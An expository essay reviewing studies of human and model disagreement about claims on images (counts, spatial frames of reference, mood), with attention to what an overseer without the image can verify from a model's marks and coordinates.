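Readers may disagree about a comment because one doesn't know what it was replying to, or because one has a stricter idea of what is insulting. Missing information and different standards call for different remedies. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tried to measure the two separately. Each annotator marked the range of ratings they would accept instead of giving a single rating.

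A wide range of accepted ratings means that an annotator is unsure, which Chen and Zhang call ambiguity. Disagreement means that annotators' ranges overlap less than ranges of that width would by chance. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, one annotator accepts 0.2 to 0.4 and another accepts 0.6 to 0.8. Both ranges are narrow, so each annotator is fairly sure, but they disagree because the ranges don't overlap. If both accept everything from 0.1 to 0.9, they don't disagree, but neither has much idea of the answer.

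Annotators rated how closely two words are related and how toxic a Wikipedia comment is, with 50 items for each task. For added context, they saw sentences using the words, or the comment's parent post. For discussion, separate groups of workers argued about items and wrote general guidelines, which the researchers added to the instructions for new annotators.

Context reduced ambiguity on the most ambiguous tenth of the items by 21.4% for words and 25.7% for comments. Guidelines reduced disagreement on the most disputed tenth by 22.2% for words and 11.2% for comments. But a tenth of 50 is only five items, and items chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely the next time, even without any remedy. The study did not include a repeat rating without a remedy, which would have measured that effect. Still, only the matching remedy (context for ambiguity, guidelines for disagreement)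 produced a significant improvement, which is hard to explain by that effect alone.

Across all items, the benefits of context were smaller. Context reduced average ambiguity, but average disagreement rose by 2.06% for words and 3.54% for comments. Neither increase was significant by the researchers' standard. Context can also raise new doubts. "Bank" and "money" became more ambiguous after annotators read a sentence about someone sitting on the bank of a river.

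Under one of the new guidelines, antonyms such as "light" and "dark" counted as similar. That may make annotators agree more, but it does so by changing the question. Someone could write a rule that any street scene under a grey sky counts as melancholy, and annotators would soon agree about the photograph. The claim would then be determinate because "melancholy" had a new meaning, and the agreement would not show that the claim had a right answer under the old meaning. Pointing out an apple in the man's lap is different, because it doesn't change what "there are 25 apples" means.

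### Replacing a caption with the image

The most obvious information to add for a claim about an image is the image itself. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tests how adding it affects disagreement. The paper's dataset, VariNLI-VE, pairs each of 225 statements with a photograph and its caption. Annotators judged whether the caption made the statement true, false or neither, and later answered the same question using the photograph instead. The same five people judged both versions of an item, giving a label, an explanation and a confidence score from 1 to 6 each time, for a total of 2,250 annotations.

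Overall, people disagreed no less when they could see the scene than when they had a caption. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all five people agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. The average was 0.47 with captions and 0.54 with images, a difference too small to rule out chance. With images, disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85. On another 27, everyone agreed both times, but the label changed.

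The image still changed the majority label on 51.1% of the items. Annotators may agree about a caption only because they all see that it leaves the question open. For example, five annotators can easily agree that the caption "a man sits on a bench" doesn't settle whether he is waiting for a friend. When they look at the photograph, one may notice that he is keeping a seat free, while another sees a man with a lap full of apples who isn't going anywhere.

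An overseer who has only a description is in much the same position as the annotators with captions. Several such overseers could agree with one another and be no closer to knowing what the image shows. The study measured agreement, which can increase without the answers getting better, so its result doesn't mean that access to the image is useless to an overseer.

The choice of items also limits the result. Earlier annotators had labelled all 225 statements neutral given the caption, and the researchers balanced them so that a third would become true, a third false and a third stay neutral with the image. A random sample of claims about photographs would contain many more that can be settled at a glance, such as the text on a sign. Annotators always saw the caption first, so their memory of it may have affected how they read the image. Three of the 21 annotators helped write the paper, but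 the main results held without them.

Annotators who disagreed usually did not feel that they were guessing. On items that split three to two, average confidence was 4.67 out of 6 with captions and 4.76 with images, compared with about 5.4 for both on unanimous items. The explanations also varied more than the labels. Among 850 pairs of explanations for items where the pattern of disagreement had changed, 157 came from people who kept their label but gave a different reason for it.

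High confidence is consistent with people sincerely interpreting a scene differently, but it doesn't prove that they do, since a person who has overlooked an apple will also be confident. Telling an oversight from a difference in interpretation would require something like showing each annotator the others' explanations, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did.

### One answer key or several?

A different kind of test, cultural consensus theory, checks whether a single answer key could have produced many people's answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced it in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for anthropologists, who interview people about their culture without knowing the right answers. An overseer who can't see the image could use it for the same reason.

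The model assumes that each person knows the answer to some share of the questions and guesses the rest. Call those shares D₁ and D₂ for two people, and suppose each question has L possible answers. If both people know an answer, they match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match with probability 1/L:

chance of a match = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / L

Subtracting the matches due to guessing, much as kappa does, leaves D₁D₂, the product of the shares of answers that the two people know. Suppose that Ana and Ben have a corrected agreement of 0.72, Ana and Cleo 0.45, and Ben and Cleo 0.40. Multiplying Ana's two figures and dividing by the third gives 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, which is the square of Ana's share. Ana therefore knows 90% of the answers, and the same method gives Ben 80% and Cleo 50%. The calculation does not require knowing the correct answers. Ana's answers can then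 count for more than Cleo's in working out the key.

With more people, the model may not fit. Ten annotators form 45 pairs, and their ten shares have to account for the agreement in every pair. If five annotators find grey photographs melancholy and the other five find them peaceful, agreement will be high within each group and low between the groups, and no set of shares will fit. Researchers usually check this with factor analysis, which looks for separate patterns behind the agreement figures. A common rule of thumb is that the strongest pattern should account for at least three times as much of the agreement as the next.

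One of the original applications used data from women in Guatemala who classified illnesses as contagious or not and as needing "hot" or "cold" remedies. A single answer key fitted their answers about contagion but not those about remedies. The same women judged the same illnesses both times, so careless informants could not explain the difference.

Many methods for combining annotators' labels don't check whether a disagreement is a mistake or one that will last. Xu and Jurgens explain that models in the tradition of Dawid and Skene (1979) assume every item has one hidden true label and attribute all disagreement to unreliable annotators or difficult items. Such a model will return an answer for "the scene is melancholy" just as it does for the number of apples. Some newer models instead estimate a separate answer for each group of annotators.

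Cultural consensus theory needs a set of similar questions, so it can't settle a single claim. A good fit can also mislead, because people who all overlook the same apples will appear to share an answer key, even though that key is wrong. A poor fit can result from ignorance as well as from lasting disagreement. If ten people who know nothing about birds guess the species in a series of photographs, their answers will show no common key, although an ornithologist could supply one.

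## Do people agree on counts, and can marks on the image prove one?

People looking at the same photograph often disagree about how many things are in it. In *Visual Question*, Gurari and Grauman compared the answers that ten paid workers had given to each of 459,861 questions about photographs and clipart scenes. They treated a question as agreed if at least nine of the ten answers matched exactly, apart from trivial differences such as "two" and "2".

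| Type of answer | Agreed, photographs | Agreed, clipart scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 74% | 74% |
| Number | 49% | 79% |
| Other | 35% | 36% |

If we sorted claims by this measure alone, we would class half of the number questions about photographs as matters of opinion. Yes-or-no questions would seem to have more definite answers, although some were about things like whether a picture looks scary.

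The measure is strict in two ways. It treats answers of 24 and 25 as disagreeing as much as answers of 24 and 3, and its nine-in-ten rule lets small individual error rates fail many counts. Suppose each worker has a 90% chance of counting correctly, independently of the others. All ten are then right 0.9¹⁰ or about 35% of the time, and exactly nine are right 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 or about 39% of the time. About a quarter of counts would therefore fail the test even if they all had a definite answer.

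The real workers were unanimous on 35% of the number questions about photographs, the same share as in this example, but exactly one worker dissented on only 14%. This suggests that the questions varied a lot in difficulty, with some counts that nearly everyone got right and others that many people got wrong.

The clipart results also suggest that people disagree about numbers when counting is difficult. Agreement on numbers was 30 percentage points higher for clipart than for photographs, while agreement in the other two rows was almost the same. The researchers suggest that counting is easier in clipart because the scenes contain fewer objects. They also trained a program to predict disagreement, and giving it an estimate of how many objects stood out in the image improved its predictions only for number questions.

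But clipart objects also have clean outlines, which removes doubts about what counts as one object. Photographs that several people have counted help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Several people counting the same picture

In a satellite image of Bird Island, South Georgia, each wandering albatross is a white dot four or five pixels in size. *Using Deep Learning to Count Albatrosses from Space* (Bowler, Fretwell and colleagues, 2019) reports that eight people counted the dots and got 508, 613, 683, 720, 862, 868, 935 and 1,016. The highest count was twice the lowest. Some observers knew the colony well, while others knew neither the place nor the species.

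No albatross in the image hides another, so this disagreement has little to do with what counts as one bird. The island held a definite number of albatrosses when the satellite passed over, but the image may not determine the exact number, because a few pixels may not be enough to tell a bird from another white object.

When people miscount animals, they usually count too few. *LVLM-COUNT* (2024) uses photographs of penguins marked by several annotators and takes the highest count as the truth because annotators tend to miss penguins. *Errors in aerial survey count data* reports the same tendency among observers in aircraft, where the gap between two observers' counts grew with the size of the flock. Aerial counts are a less clean test than photographs because two observers may not have quite the same view. Overlooked animals would explain why counts are consistently low, which would be hard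 to explain as a mere difference of opinion.

Taking the highest count risks overcounting, because people can mistake background patterns in the penguin photographs for penguins. For the albatrosses, this rule would give 1,016, which is 81 more than the researchers' reference observer counted, and nobody knows how many of those 81 were birds.

Images with nothing to count can hide disagreement about counts. In *Lessons learned from surveying Galápagos marine iguanas using drones*, average agreement between experts' counts was 96% across 465 aerial images, but only 83% on the images that contained iguanas.

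Volunteers for one project identified and counted animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016), in *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, combined the answers of about 27 volunteers per photograph. The combined answer matched the experts' on the species in 98% of photographs but on the number of animals in only 75%. The experts agreed with each other on the number in only 74% of the 135 photographs that more than one of them had classified, even though every number from 11 to 50 counted as the same answer.

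Observers agree far more on a herd's species than on its size. This is probably because they can recognise a wildebeest from one animal but have to find every animal to count the herd, rather than because size is less a matter of fact.

### What counts as one apple?

In 86% of the Serengeti photographs, the middle half of the volunteers' counts spanned no more than three neighbouring options. The photographs with wider ranges had animals in both the foreground and the background, and their counts tended to cluster around two values. The researchers presume that some volunteers counted only the nearby animals and others counted all of them.

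If people were overlooking animals, their counts would normally spread over a range. Two clusters suggest that people were answering two different questions, so both groups may have counted correctly. Telling everyone to include distant animals would probably merge the clusters.

Parts of objects also make it unclear what to count. *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (2024) tested image generators with requests such as one apple and half of another. It found the resulting pictures harder to score, partly because a question such as "Are there apples?" doesn't distinguish whole apples from slices or quarters.

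The street photograph could raise the same problem. Suppose it shows 23 whole apples, an apple core and a red sliver of an apple behind the crate. A shop window reflects one of the apples, and the crate's label has another painted on it. People could agree on what each of these is and still give any total from 23 to 27.

A rule on whether to count cores and reflections would settle most of this, and someone could write it before looking at the photograph. The model can also avoid the problem by describing what it counted, for example "23 whole apples, a core and one that is mostly hidden", so that an overseer can apply whichever rule suits the purpose. The sliver is harder if it might equally be part of a red ball, because a rule about which apples to count can't determine whether it is an apple.

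None of these datasets records which disagreements came from miscounting and which from different counting rules. The albatross counts show how much miscounting can make people disagree even when their rules hardly differ. Those counts, the tendency to undercount and the effect of group size suggest that most disagreement about counts more likely comes from the difficulty of counting than from different rules. The rest comes from claims whose wording leaves the answer open, which more careful counting won't settle.

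### Asking the model to point

An overseer who receives only the answer "25" can't tell whether the model counted anything. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested five models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a chicken with three legs. All five models were right every time about the unaltered versions. On the altered pictures their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version, such as two legs for the chicken. Newer models have replaced these five, but the result shows why agreement between models is weak evidence for a count. Several models can agree on two legs because they have all learned that chickens normally have two.

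Asking the model to mark each object ties the number more closely to the image. In a method called Point-then-Count, the model gives the coordinates of every object it counts, then states the total. In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to do this and, for comparison, trained the same models to answer directly. One set of training images showed one to nine coloured shapes on a black background, and the other consisted of photographs of up to ten objects on tables and floors. The researchers then tested the models on larger counts than any in training.

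| What the trained model does | Accuracy on 10–18 shapes | Accuracy on photographs of 11–20 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 31–45% | 2–19% |
| Points, then states a total | 20–97% | 1–26% |
| Points, and a program counts the points | 82–98% | 16–34% |

Each range runs from the worst of the four models to the best. Counting the points by program worked better than using the model's stated total, because the two often differed. On images with more shapes, the smallest model's stated total matched the number of points it gave only 21% of the time.

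The paper reports that the points were correctly grounded in more than 94% of cases. That figure is an F1 score, which combines the share of points that land on a target with the share of targets that receive a point. It applies to the images of shapes. The paper does not report a score for the photographs, where counting was much less accurate.

A model with a high F1 score can also get many totals wrong, because missing one object makes an exact count wrong. If a model has an independent 98% chance of marking each of 25 apples correctly, it has only about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of marking them all correctly. In the experiment with 10 to 18 shapes, the whole set of points was correct for 76% to 98% of images, depending on the model.

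Alghisi and colleagues also tested where the stated total comes from, using images with up to nine shapes. When they gave a model the correct coordinates but replaced the image with a black square, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. When they kept the image but deleted one of the coordinates, accuracy fell by more than 80 points. The models were counting the entries in their lists, so the points accurately showed how they reached the total. This also means that a model that had listed 24 points would usually answer 24 even if the image contained 25 objects.

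### Omitted, duplicate and phantom marks

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, used marks to find out how counts go wrong. They gave nine models 682 images of dots or everyday objects. A model could place numbered marks on an image, look at the result and add more marks before answering. Where the researchers had a reference point for every object, a program matched the model's marks to those points and sorted the errors into three kinds:

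- An omission is an object with no mark.
- A duplicate is a second mark on an object that already has one.
- A phantom is a mark that isn't close enough to any object.

In one photograph of 25 apples, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed 24 marks, each on a different apple. It missed one apple and answered 24.

The number of marks follows from the three kinds of error:

marks = true count − omissions + duplicates + phantoms

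For the apples this is 25 − 1 + 0 + 0 = 24. The errors can also cancel. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 46 marks on a photograph of 46 logs and gave the right answer, but it missed two logs, marked one twice and put one mark where there was no log. The program that Bowler and colleagues built to find albatrosses counted 909 birds, close to the reference observer's 935, but only 752 of its detections matched birds that the observer had marked.

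The table gives errors per 100 objects for five of the nine models, across the dot images and the photographs of larger groups.

| Model | Omissions | Duplicates | Phantoms | Answer equals number of marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.5 | 1.3 | 12.6 | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1 | 1.4 | 22.4 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27.6 | 3.9 | 21.2 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.0 | 8.1 | 55.2 | 51% |
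| GPT-5 mini | 79.4 | 2.2 | 31.9 | 65% |

Some of these omissions are misplaced marks. If a model detects an apple but puts the mark too far to one side, the program records both a phantom and an omission. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures for phantoms and omissions are nearly equal, which is what misplaced marks would produce.

Misplaced marks can't explain all the omissions, though. On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, Flash-Lite had 38.1 omissions and 24.8 phantoms per 100 objects. Even if every phantom was a misplaced mark, about 13 objects in 100 would still have received no mark. Duplicates were much rarer, at 4.4 per 100 objects. The researchers compare this with children learning to count, who skip things more often than they count them twice.

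Human annotators supplied the reference points for the photographs. If they overlooked objects, as people counting penguins do, some of the phantoms may be real objects that the model found.

Marking the objects rarely made the answers more accurate, so the value of the marks to an overseer is that they leave a record to check. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, only one model improved by more than chance could easily explain, from 65.6% to 78.9%. On photographs of larger groups, no model improved reliably. Without marks, the nine models counted the larger groups exactly right between 11% and 52% of the time, and even the best was right only about one time in five when there were more than 60 objects. The models ran with low reasoning effort, and stronger ones now exist, so these figures don't show the limit of what AI can count.

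### What the marks can reveal

An overseer who can't see the photograph of the apples can still count the 24 marks to check that they match the stated answer. The overseer can also send a small crop around each mark to an independent checker and ask what is in it. If two marks are close together, one crop containing both will usually show whether they are on the same apple. Sometimes the coordinates alone are enough to spot phantoms, since the audit found that they often came in evenly spaced rows across the image.

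| Problem | What the overseer can check | Does the check find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer differs from the number of marks | Count the marks | Always |
| Phantom | A crop around the mark | Usually |
| Duplicate | A crop containing both marks | Usually, unless the objects are tightly packed |
| Omission | No mark to check | Only by luck |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answer of 24 passes every check in the table, even though the model missed an apple. If a second photograph were identical except that the missed apple had been removed, the model could produce the same marks, crops and answer for both, but the answer would be right only for the second. An overseer given the same evidence in both cases couldn't tell which photograph it came from.

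A missed apple is visible in the crops only if it happens to appear at the edge of a neighbour's crop. Otherwise, finding it requires access to the rest of the image, for example through a second model that can point to the apple. Like boxes, checked marks alone establish only that there are at least 24 apples.

Removing the errors an overseer can find may even make a correct total wrong. A careful overseer checking the count of 46 logs would discard the phantom and the duplicate and arrive at 44. Every remaining mark would be on a different log, but the total would be two too low because the two missed logs would still be unmarked.

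A mismatch between a model's marks and its answer shows that the marks don't support the answer, but the answer may still be right. In the audit by Jia and colleagues, when a model's stated count differed from its number of marks, the stated count was closer to the truth 83% of the time. In those cases, the model had often detected that its marks were incomplete. An overseer who rejected every mismatch would therefore discard many answers that were more accurate than the marks.

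The audit gives the overseer little reason to rely on the model itself to find objects it missed. After each round of marking, the researchers asked the model whether any object was still unmarked. When they dropped that question, Flash-Lite's accuracy on a set of harder images rose from 39.9% to 45.5%. With the question, the model more often gave a larger number without marking anything new, and that number was right in only 17% of those cases.

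In another test, the researchers secretly deleted one correct mark and returned the image to the model. On photographs, Gemini 3.7 Flash restored the mark or started again in 70% of cases, Flash-Lite in 34% and GPT-5 mini in 22%. Each model had already found the object once, so the rates would probably be lower for objects it had never noticed.

To avoid missing objects, the researchers cut each image into four overlapping tiles and had the model mark the objects in each one. A program then merged marks that were almost in the same place. The photographs contained six objects on average, but the average count was 9.9, because a large object could appear in several tiles and receive a separate mark in each.

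An overseer who can't see the image can still detect an error by having the model count twice, because if the totals differ, at least one is wrong. When Flash-Lite counted the same dots in opposite orders, its totals agreed only 44% of the time, compared with 65% when it repeated the same order. Matching totals prove much less, since the model may miss the same object both times.

Two sets of marks can also give a rough estimate of how many objects are missing from both. Suppose two models each mark 20 apples, and 16 of the apples are the same. Together they found 24. The second model found 16 of the first model's 20 apples, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the apples in the photograph, there are 20 / 0.8 = 25 in total, so neither model marked one of them. The calculation assumes that every apple is equally easy to find and that the models miss apples independently. An apple wedged under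 the crate breaks both assumptions because both models will probably miss it, and the estimate will tend to be too low.

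## Do people agree on where one object stands relative to another?

Two people can see the plant and the bench clearly and still disagree about which side of the bench the plant is on. In the street photograph, the plant is to the right of the bench as the viewer sees it, but the bench faces the camera, so the plant is on the seated man's left. Both descriptions are correct, and a closer look won't settle whether "to the right of the bench" means the viewer's right or the man's.

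The two descriptions use different frames of reference. A frame of reference is the viewpoint from which people read words such as "left" and "behind". In the viewer's frame, directions depend on where the viewer or camera is, and in the object's frame, they depend on which way the object faces. A ball has no front, so it has no left or right of its own. Linguists also recognise an absolute frame, as in "north of the bench", but English speakers rarely use it for things this close together.

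English speakers who use the viewer's frame say something is "in front of" an object if it is nearer to them than the object is, as if the object were facing them. But they still use their own left and right, not those of an object facing them. Whether the viewer's frame conflicts with the object's own frame therefore depends on which way the object faces.

| The bench faces | "Left" and "right" | "In front of" and "behind" |
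|---|---|---|
| The camera | The frames conflict | The frames agree |
| Away from the camera | The frames agree | The frames conflict |
| Sideways | The viewer's left or right is the bench's front or back | The viewer's front or back is the bench's left or right |

### Two decisions behind a high score

Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022), in *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, collected 10,972 captions such as "The potted plant is at the right side of the bench", each paired with a photograph and marked true or false. Two new annotators labelled 500 of them and matched the official answer 95.4% of the time. Kappa was 0.895, but two decisions by the researchers helped produce that figure, so it may overstate how much people agree about positions.

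One rule was to count a caption as true if either frame made it true. In the photograph for the caption about the plant, the bench faces the camera and the plant is on the viewer's left, which is the bench's right. The caption is true under this rule, but so is "The potted plant is at the left side of the bench". Annotators can agree on both answers without agreeing on a frame. An overseer who learned only that the caption was true wouldn't know which end of the bench the plant was at. Three models that the researchers trained on the dataset classified the caption as false, which would have been correct in the viewer's frame.

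The researchers also worked out which frame made each of the 616 true captions about left and right true. Of these, 84% were true only in the viewer's frame, 11% only in the object's frame, and 5% in both. Without the rule, annotators who chose different frames could have disagreed about any of the 95% that were true in only one frame, unless the object had no front and only the viewer's frame could be used.

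The researchers also dropped captions with weak agreement. At least three people checked each of the 12,809 original captions without seeing its label, and the researchers kept a caption if at least two thirds of its checkers agreed with the label. All the checkers agreed on just 69.1% of the captions.

That is a stricter measure than the 95.4%, because one dissenter breaks full agreement. A fairer comparison is how often a single checker agreed with the label. Another 16.5% of captions had some dissent but reached two-thirds agreement. If every caption had exactly three checkers (the average was 3.1), a checker agreed with the label on between 80% and 85% of the original captions and about 94% of those the researchers kept. The two new annotators matched the labels at a similar rate on the final set, so the filter seems to have removed captions that people really dispute, rather than captions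 that happened to get a careless checker.

### Which relations divide people?

Liu and colleagues examined 100 captions on which annotators had disagreed. They attributed about 30 of the disagreements to mistakes and judged the other captions ambiguous. If that sample is typical, about a fifth of the original captions were ambiguous, even though the annotators knew that either frame of reference was acceptable.

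Annotators disagreed most about relations such as "at the side of" and "in front of", which require them to decide which way an object faces. Accepting both frames of reference doesn't resolve a disagreement about where the object's front is. Annotators also disagreed about "near" and "close to". They disagreed least about parts and containers, as in "part of" and "inside", where the viewpoint makes no difference.

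People's choice of frame also varies systematically. True captions about left and right relied on the object's frame alone 16% of the time when they mentioned a person and 9% when they didn't, perhaps because a person's point of view is easier to imagine than a suitcase's. The paper also cites a comparison of schoolchildren in Australia who described drawings of a person and a tree. Speakers of Standard Australian English preferred the viewer's frame for "in front of" and "behind", while speakers of Aboriginal English preferred the object's. Most of the annotators for *Visual Spatial Reasoning* were native English speakers, and about half lived in Britain, so their 84% may not hold elsewhere.

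### Asking people which frame they used

In *Rel3D*, Goyal, Yang and colleagues (2020) found out which frame people chose without mentioning frames beforehand. Workers received a phrase such as "person to the left of car" and moved two computer-generated objects around an empty room until the phrase was true. They then saw their scene from another camera position and said whether the phrase was still true. Workers who had used the car's own left would say yes, since moving the camera doesn't turn the car, while those who had used the viewer's left would say no.

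The workers' choices depended on both the object and the relation. When many workers used an object's frame for "left", many also tended to use it for "right", with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation between "in front of" and "behind" was only 0.4, and for some objects, such as cameras, workers made very different choices for the two.

The paper gives the share of each frame only in a chart, but the image counts in *Supplementary Material for Rel3D* (Goyal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) partly show the split. For "left" and "right", the dataset has more images in the viewer's frame than in the object's, even though the researchers took only 3 camera views of each viewer-frame scene and 12 of each object-frame scene. Workers therefore almost certainly used the viewer's frame more often for these words. For "in front of", "behind" and "to the side of", more images are in the object's frame,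 but the extra camera views could explain that.

The researchers then split each of these five relations into two, one for each frame. People's accuracy on the ten new relations ranged from 93.8% to 98.8%. As in *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, part of this agreement comes from filtering, because the researchers kept only images whose labels most reviewers had confirmed.

Many disputed claims about position therefore seem to become clearly true or false once someone names the frame of reference. Neither study measured this effect directly, which would require showing people the same pictures with and without a named frame.

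Later datasets specify the frame of reference in their rules. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Spatial Relations?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines six relations by coordinates, and 60% of its questions ask the reader to take the position of someone or something in the picture. Three students answered 500 questions, and their majority answer was right 98.4% of the time. A majority vote overstates individual accuracy, since three people who were each right 92.5% of the time, independently, would do equally well. Checkers had also sent faulty questions back for correction. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) describes a simpler rule of using the camera's view throughout and leaving people out of the pictures, so that no caption can refer to a person's own left.

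### Which frame does a model use?

An overseer who reads "the plant is to the right of the bench" needs to know which frame of reference the model used. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced COMFORT, a test of which frame models use. In one part, a ball circles an object with a clear front, such as a car, while a person stands nearby. The researchers asked nine models questions such as whether the ball was to the right of the car. Some questions specified the viewpoint of the camera, the car or the person, and others didn't specify one.

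When the question didn't specify a frame of reference, six of the nine models favoured the viewer's, and the other three had no clear preference. Specifying the car's or the person's viewpoint gave the question a definite answer, but all nine models still did little better than chance. GPT-4o was right 78.3% of the time from the camera's viewpoint and about 51% on average from the other two. All nine models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models do.

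Even the "viewer's frame" differs between languages. Many speakers of Hausa, a West African language, apply their own front and back directly to a ball, so something "in front of" the ball is on its far side, which English speakers would call "behind". Tamil speakers tend to rotate the whole frame, which swaps left and right as well as front and back. GPT-4o followed the English convention in both Hausa and Tamil. A Hausa speaker who relied on its description could look on the wrong side of the ball even though the model had identified the objects' positions correctly.

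Research from 2026 still treats unstated frames as a problem. Chen, Wei and Liao (2026), in *AlloEgo-VLM*, report that models often give inconsistent answers when a question omits the frame, and they built a dataset that gives the answer in both frames. *Human-Centric Image Captioning with Subject-Centered Spatial Understanding* (2026) raises the same problem for detailed descriptions of people. It notes that accuracy drops sharply when models switch to the subject's frame, but it cites COMFORT and the test *FoREST* (2025) for this, so it is not separate evidence about newer models.

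A photograph's camera position offers a default viewpoint, but a three-dimensional scan of a room can be viewed from anywhere. Nanri, Reichard and colleagues (2026) point out in *3D Segmentation Using Viewpoint-Dependent Spatial Relationships* that most methods for finding objects in such scenes from a description don't represent the observer's viewpoint, which leaves words like "left" ambiguous. Left and right can also change during a video, because a plant on the viewer's right may be on the left once the camera has moved to the other side of the bench.

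### Why a frame doesn't help with "near"

The distance between the plant and the bench is the same from every viewpoint, so specifying a frame of reference doesn't determine whether they are near each other. People can agree that the gap is four metres and still disagree about whether that counts as near.

The meaning of "near" also depends on the objects. The models that Liu, Emerson and Collier trained were right about relations such as "near" and "far from" almost 75% of the time, but their accuracy fell to chance on kinds of object they hadn't seen in training. The researchers' explanation is that being near an oven is very different from being near a train. Someone four metres from a train is near it, but few people would say the same of someone four metres from an oven.

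In *Rel3D*, however, people were right about "near" 96.6% of the time, as often as they were about many relations with a named frame, but right about "far from" only 77.7% of the time. The scenes contained two objects in an empty room, with nothing else to suggest a scale, and the filter had already removed images that most reviewers disputed. "Far from" was also one of the rarest relations in the dataset, so its figure is less certain. The score for "near" shows that people can agree about clear cases, but it doesn't show how far apart two objects can be before people stop calling them near.

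*Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* avoids the question by comparing two pictures. The caption "scissors close to the door" goes with the picture where the scissors are closer to the door. The comparison has a definite answer unless the distances are almost equal, but it doesn't establish whether the scissors are close in either picture.

Directions don't have sharp boundaries either. COMFORT counts the ball as in front of the car if it is anywhere within 90 degrees of straight ahead, though the researchers acknowledge that the range people accept varies by person and situation. A ball at 80 degrees is almost directly beside the car, and some people wouldn't call that "in front" in any frame. Naming the frame settles most positions around the car, but people can still disagree about borderline ones like this.

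### What an overseer could calculate

How much an overseer can work out from the boxes around two objects depends heavily on the frame of reference. Goyal and colleagues trained one program to judge spatial relations from the objects' two-dimensional boxes and another to judge them from the objects' exact positions, sizes and orientations in three dimensions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

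| Relation | Frame | Flat boxes | Exact 3D measurements | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of | Viewer's | 94.8% | 95.6% | 98.8% |
| Left of | Object's | 71.7% | 81.7% | 95.0% |
| Right of | Viewer's | 93.5% | 96.5% | 98.3% |
| Right of | Object's | 51.7% | 80.8% | 95.8% |
| In front of | Viewer's | 93.1% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| In front of | Object's | 62.5% | 89.1% | 93.8% |
| Behind | Viewer's | 94.5% | 97.7% | 96.1% |
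| Behind | Object's | 57.6% | 80.3% | 97.0% |

In the viewer's frame, the boxes are almost enough. It may seem surprising that they work for "behind", since a flat box doesn't record depth, but the objects usually stood on the same floor. From a normal camera position, the base of a more distant object appears higher in the picture. For a level camera above flat ground:

distance = focal length × camera height / pixels between the horizon and the object's base

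Suppose the street photograph is 1,000 pixels wide, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres above the pavement. The base of the bench is 300 pixels below the horizon and the base of the plant is 250, so the bench is 5 metres away and the plant 6. The bench's box is centred 400 pixels left of the middle of the image, and the plant's is centred 400 pixels right of it. Multiplying each offset by the object's distance and dividing by the focal length puts the bench 2 metres to the left and the plant 2.4 metres to the right. So the plant is 4.4 metres further right than the bench and 1 metre further away.

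To convert this to the bench's frame, the overseer also needs the direction the bench faces. Call it θ and measure it clockwise from above, so that θ is 0° if the bench faces directly away from the camera and 180° if it faces the camera. Then:

metres in front of the bench = (metres further right × sin θ) + (metres further away × cos θ)

metres to the bench's right = (metres further right × cos θ) − (metres further away × sin θ)

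At 180° these come to −1 and −4.4, so the plant is 1 metre behind the bench and 4.4 metres to its left. "Left" is the safer claim because the estimate of the bench's direction would have to be at least 77 degrees off to make it wrong, while an error of 13 degrees could turn "behind" into "in front of". Placing the plant just over a metre too close would do the same. Hodan and colleagues found that even the best model in their test often misjudged distance by more than the object's size, so an overseer shouldn't rely on a model's depth estimate for a gap this small.

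Some of these inputs are easy to check. An independent checker given a crop of each box can confirm that one contains a plant and the other a bench, and can usually tell which way the bench faces. It is harder to check which way a person faces, because the head and body may point in different directions. Goyal and colleagues mention that it is unclear whether "in front of" a man means in front of his face or his torso.

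With a tight crop, the overseer may also have to trust that the plant isn't standing on a ledge, where the distance formula fails. No crop can show which frame of reference the model used. If the model reports only that the plant is "to the right", it may have used the viewer's frame correctly or the bench's frame incorrectly. Once the report specifies the frame, the overseer can check the claim against the coordinates.

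"The bench" also implies that there is only one. Liu, Emerson and Collier removed photographs that contained several objects of either kind, so their annotators never had to work out which bench a caption meant. The overseer of the street photograph can't assume there is only one bench. If a second bench stands behind the cyclists, to the right of the plant, every crop and coordinate could be correct and the description would still not specify which bench the plant is to the right of. To rule out a second bench, the overseer has to search the whole picture.

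## Do people agree on mood, style and intent?

Whether the plant is to the right of the bench depends on whose right the speaker means. Whether the street photograph is melancholy depends on whose feeling the speaker means, and there are at least three possibilities:

- The man on the bench feels melancholy.
- The picture expresses melancholy.
- The picture makes the person looking at it feel melancholy.

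The mood of an image can depend on whose feelings are meant. Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset*, give the example of a photograph of an athlete who has just lost. The athlete looks sad, but a fan of the winning team may be happy to see it. Naming a frame of reference seems to settle most disputes about left and right, but researchers who specify whose feelings they mean still find a lot of disagreement about mood.

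### What a pictured person feels

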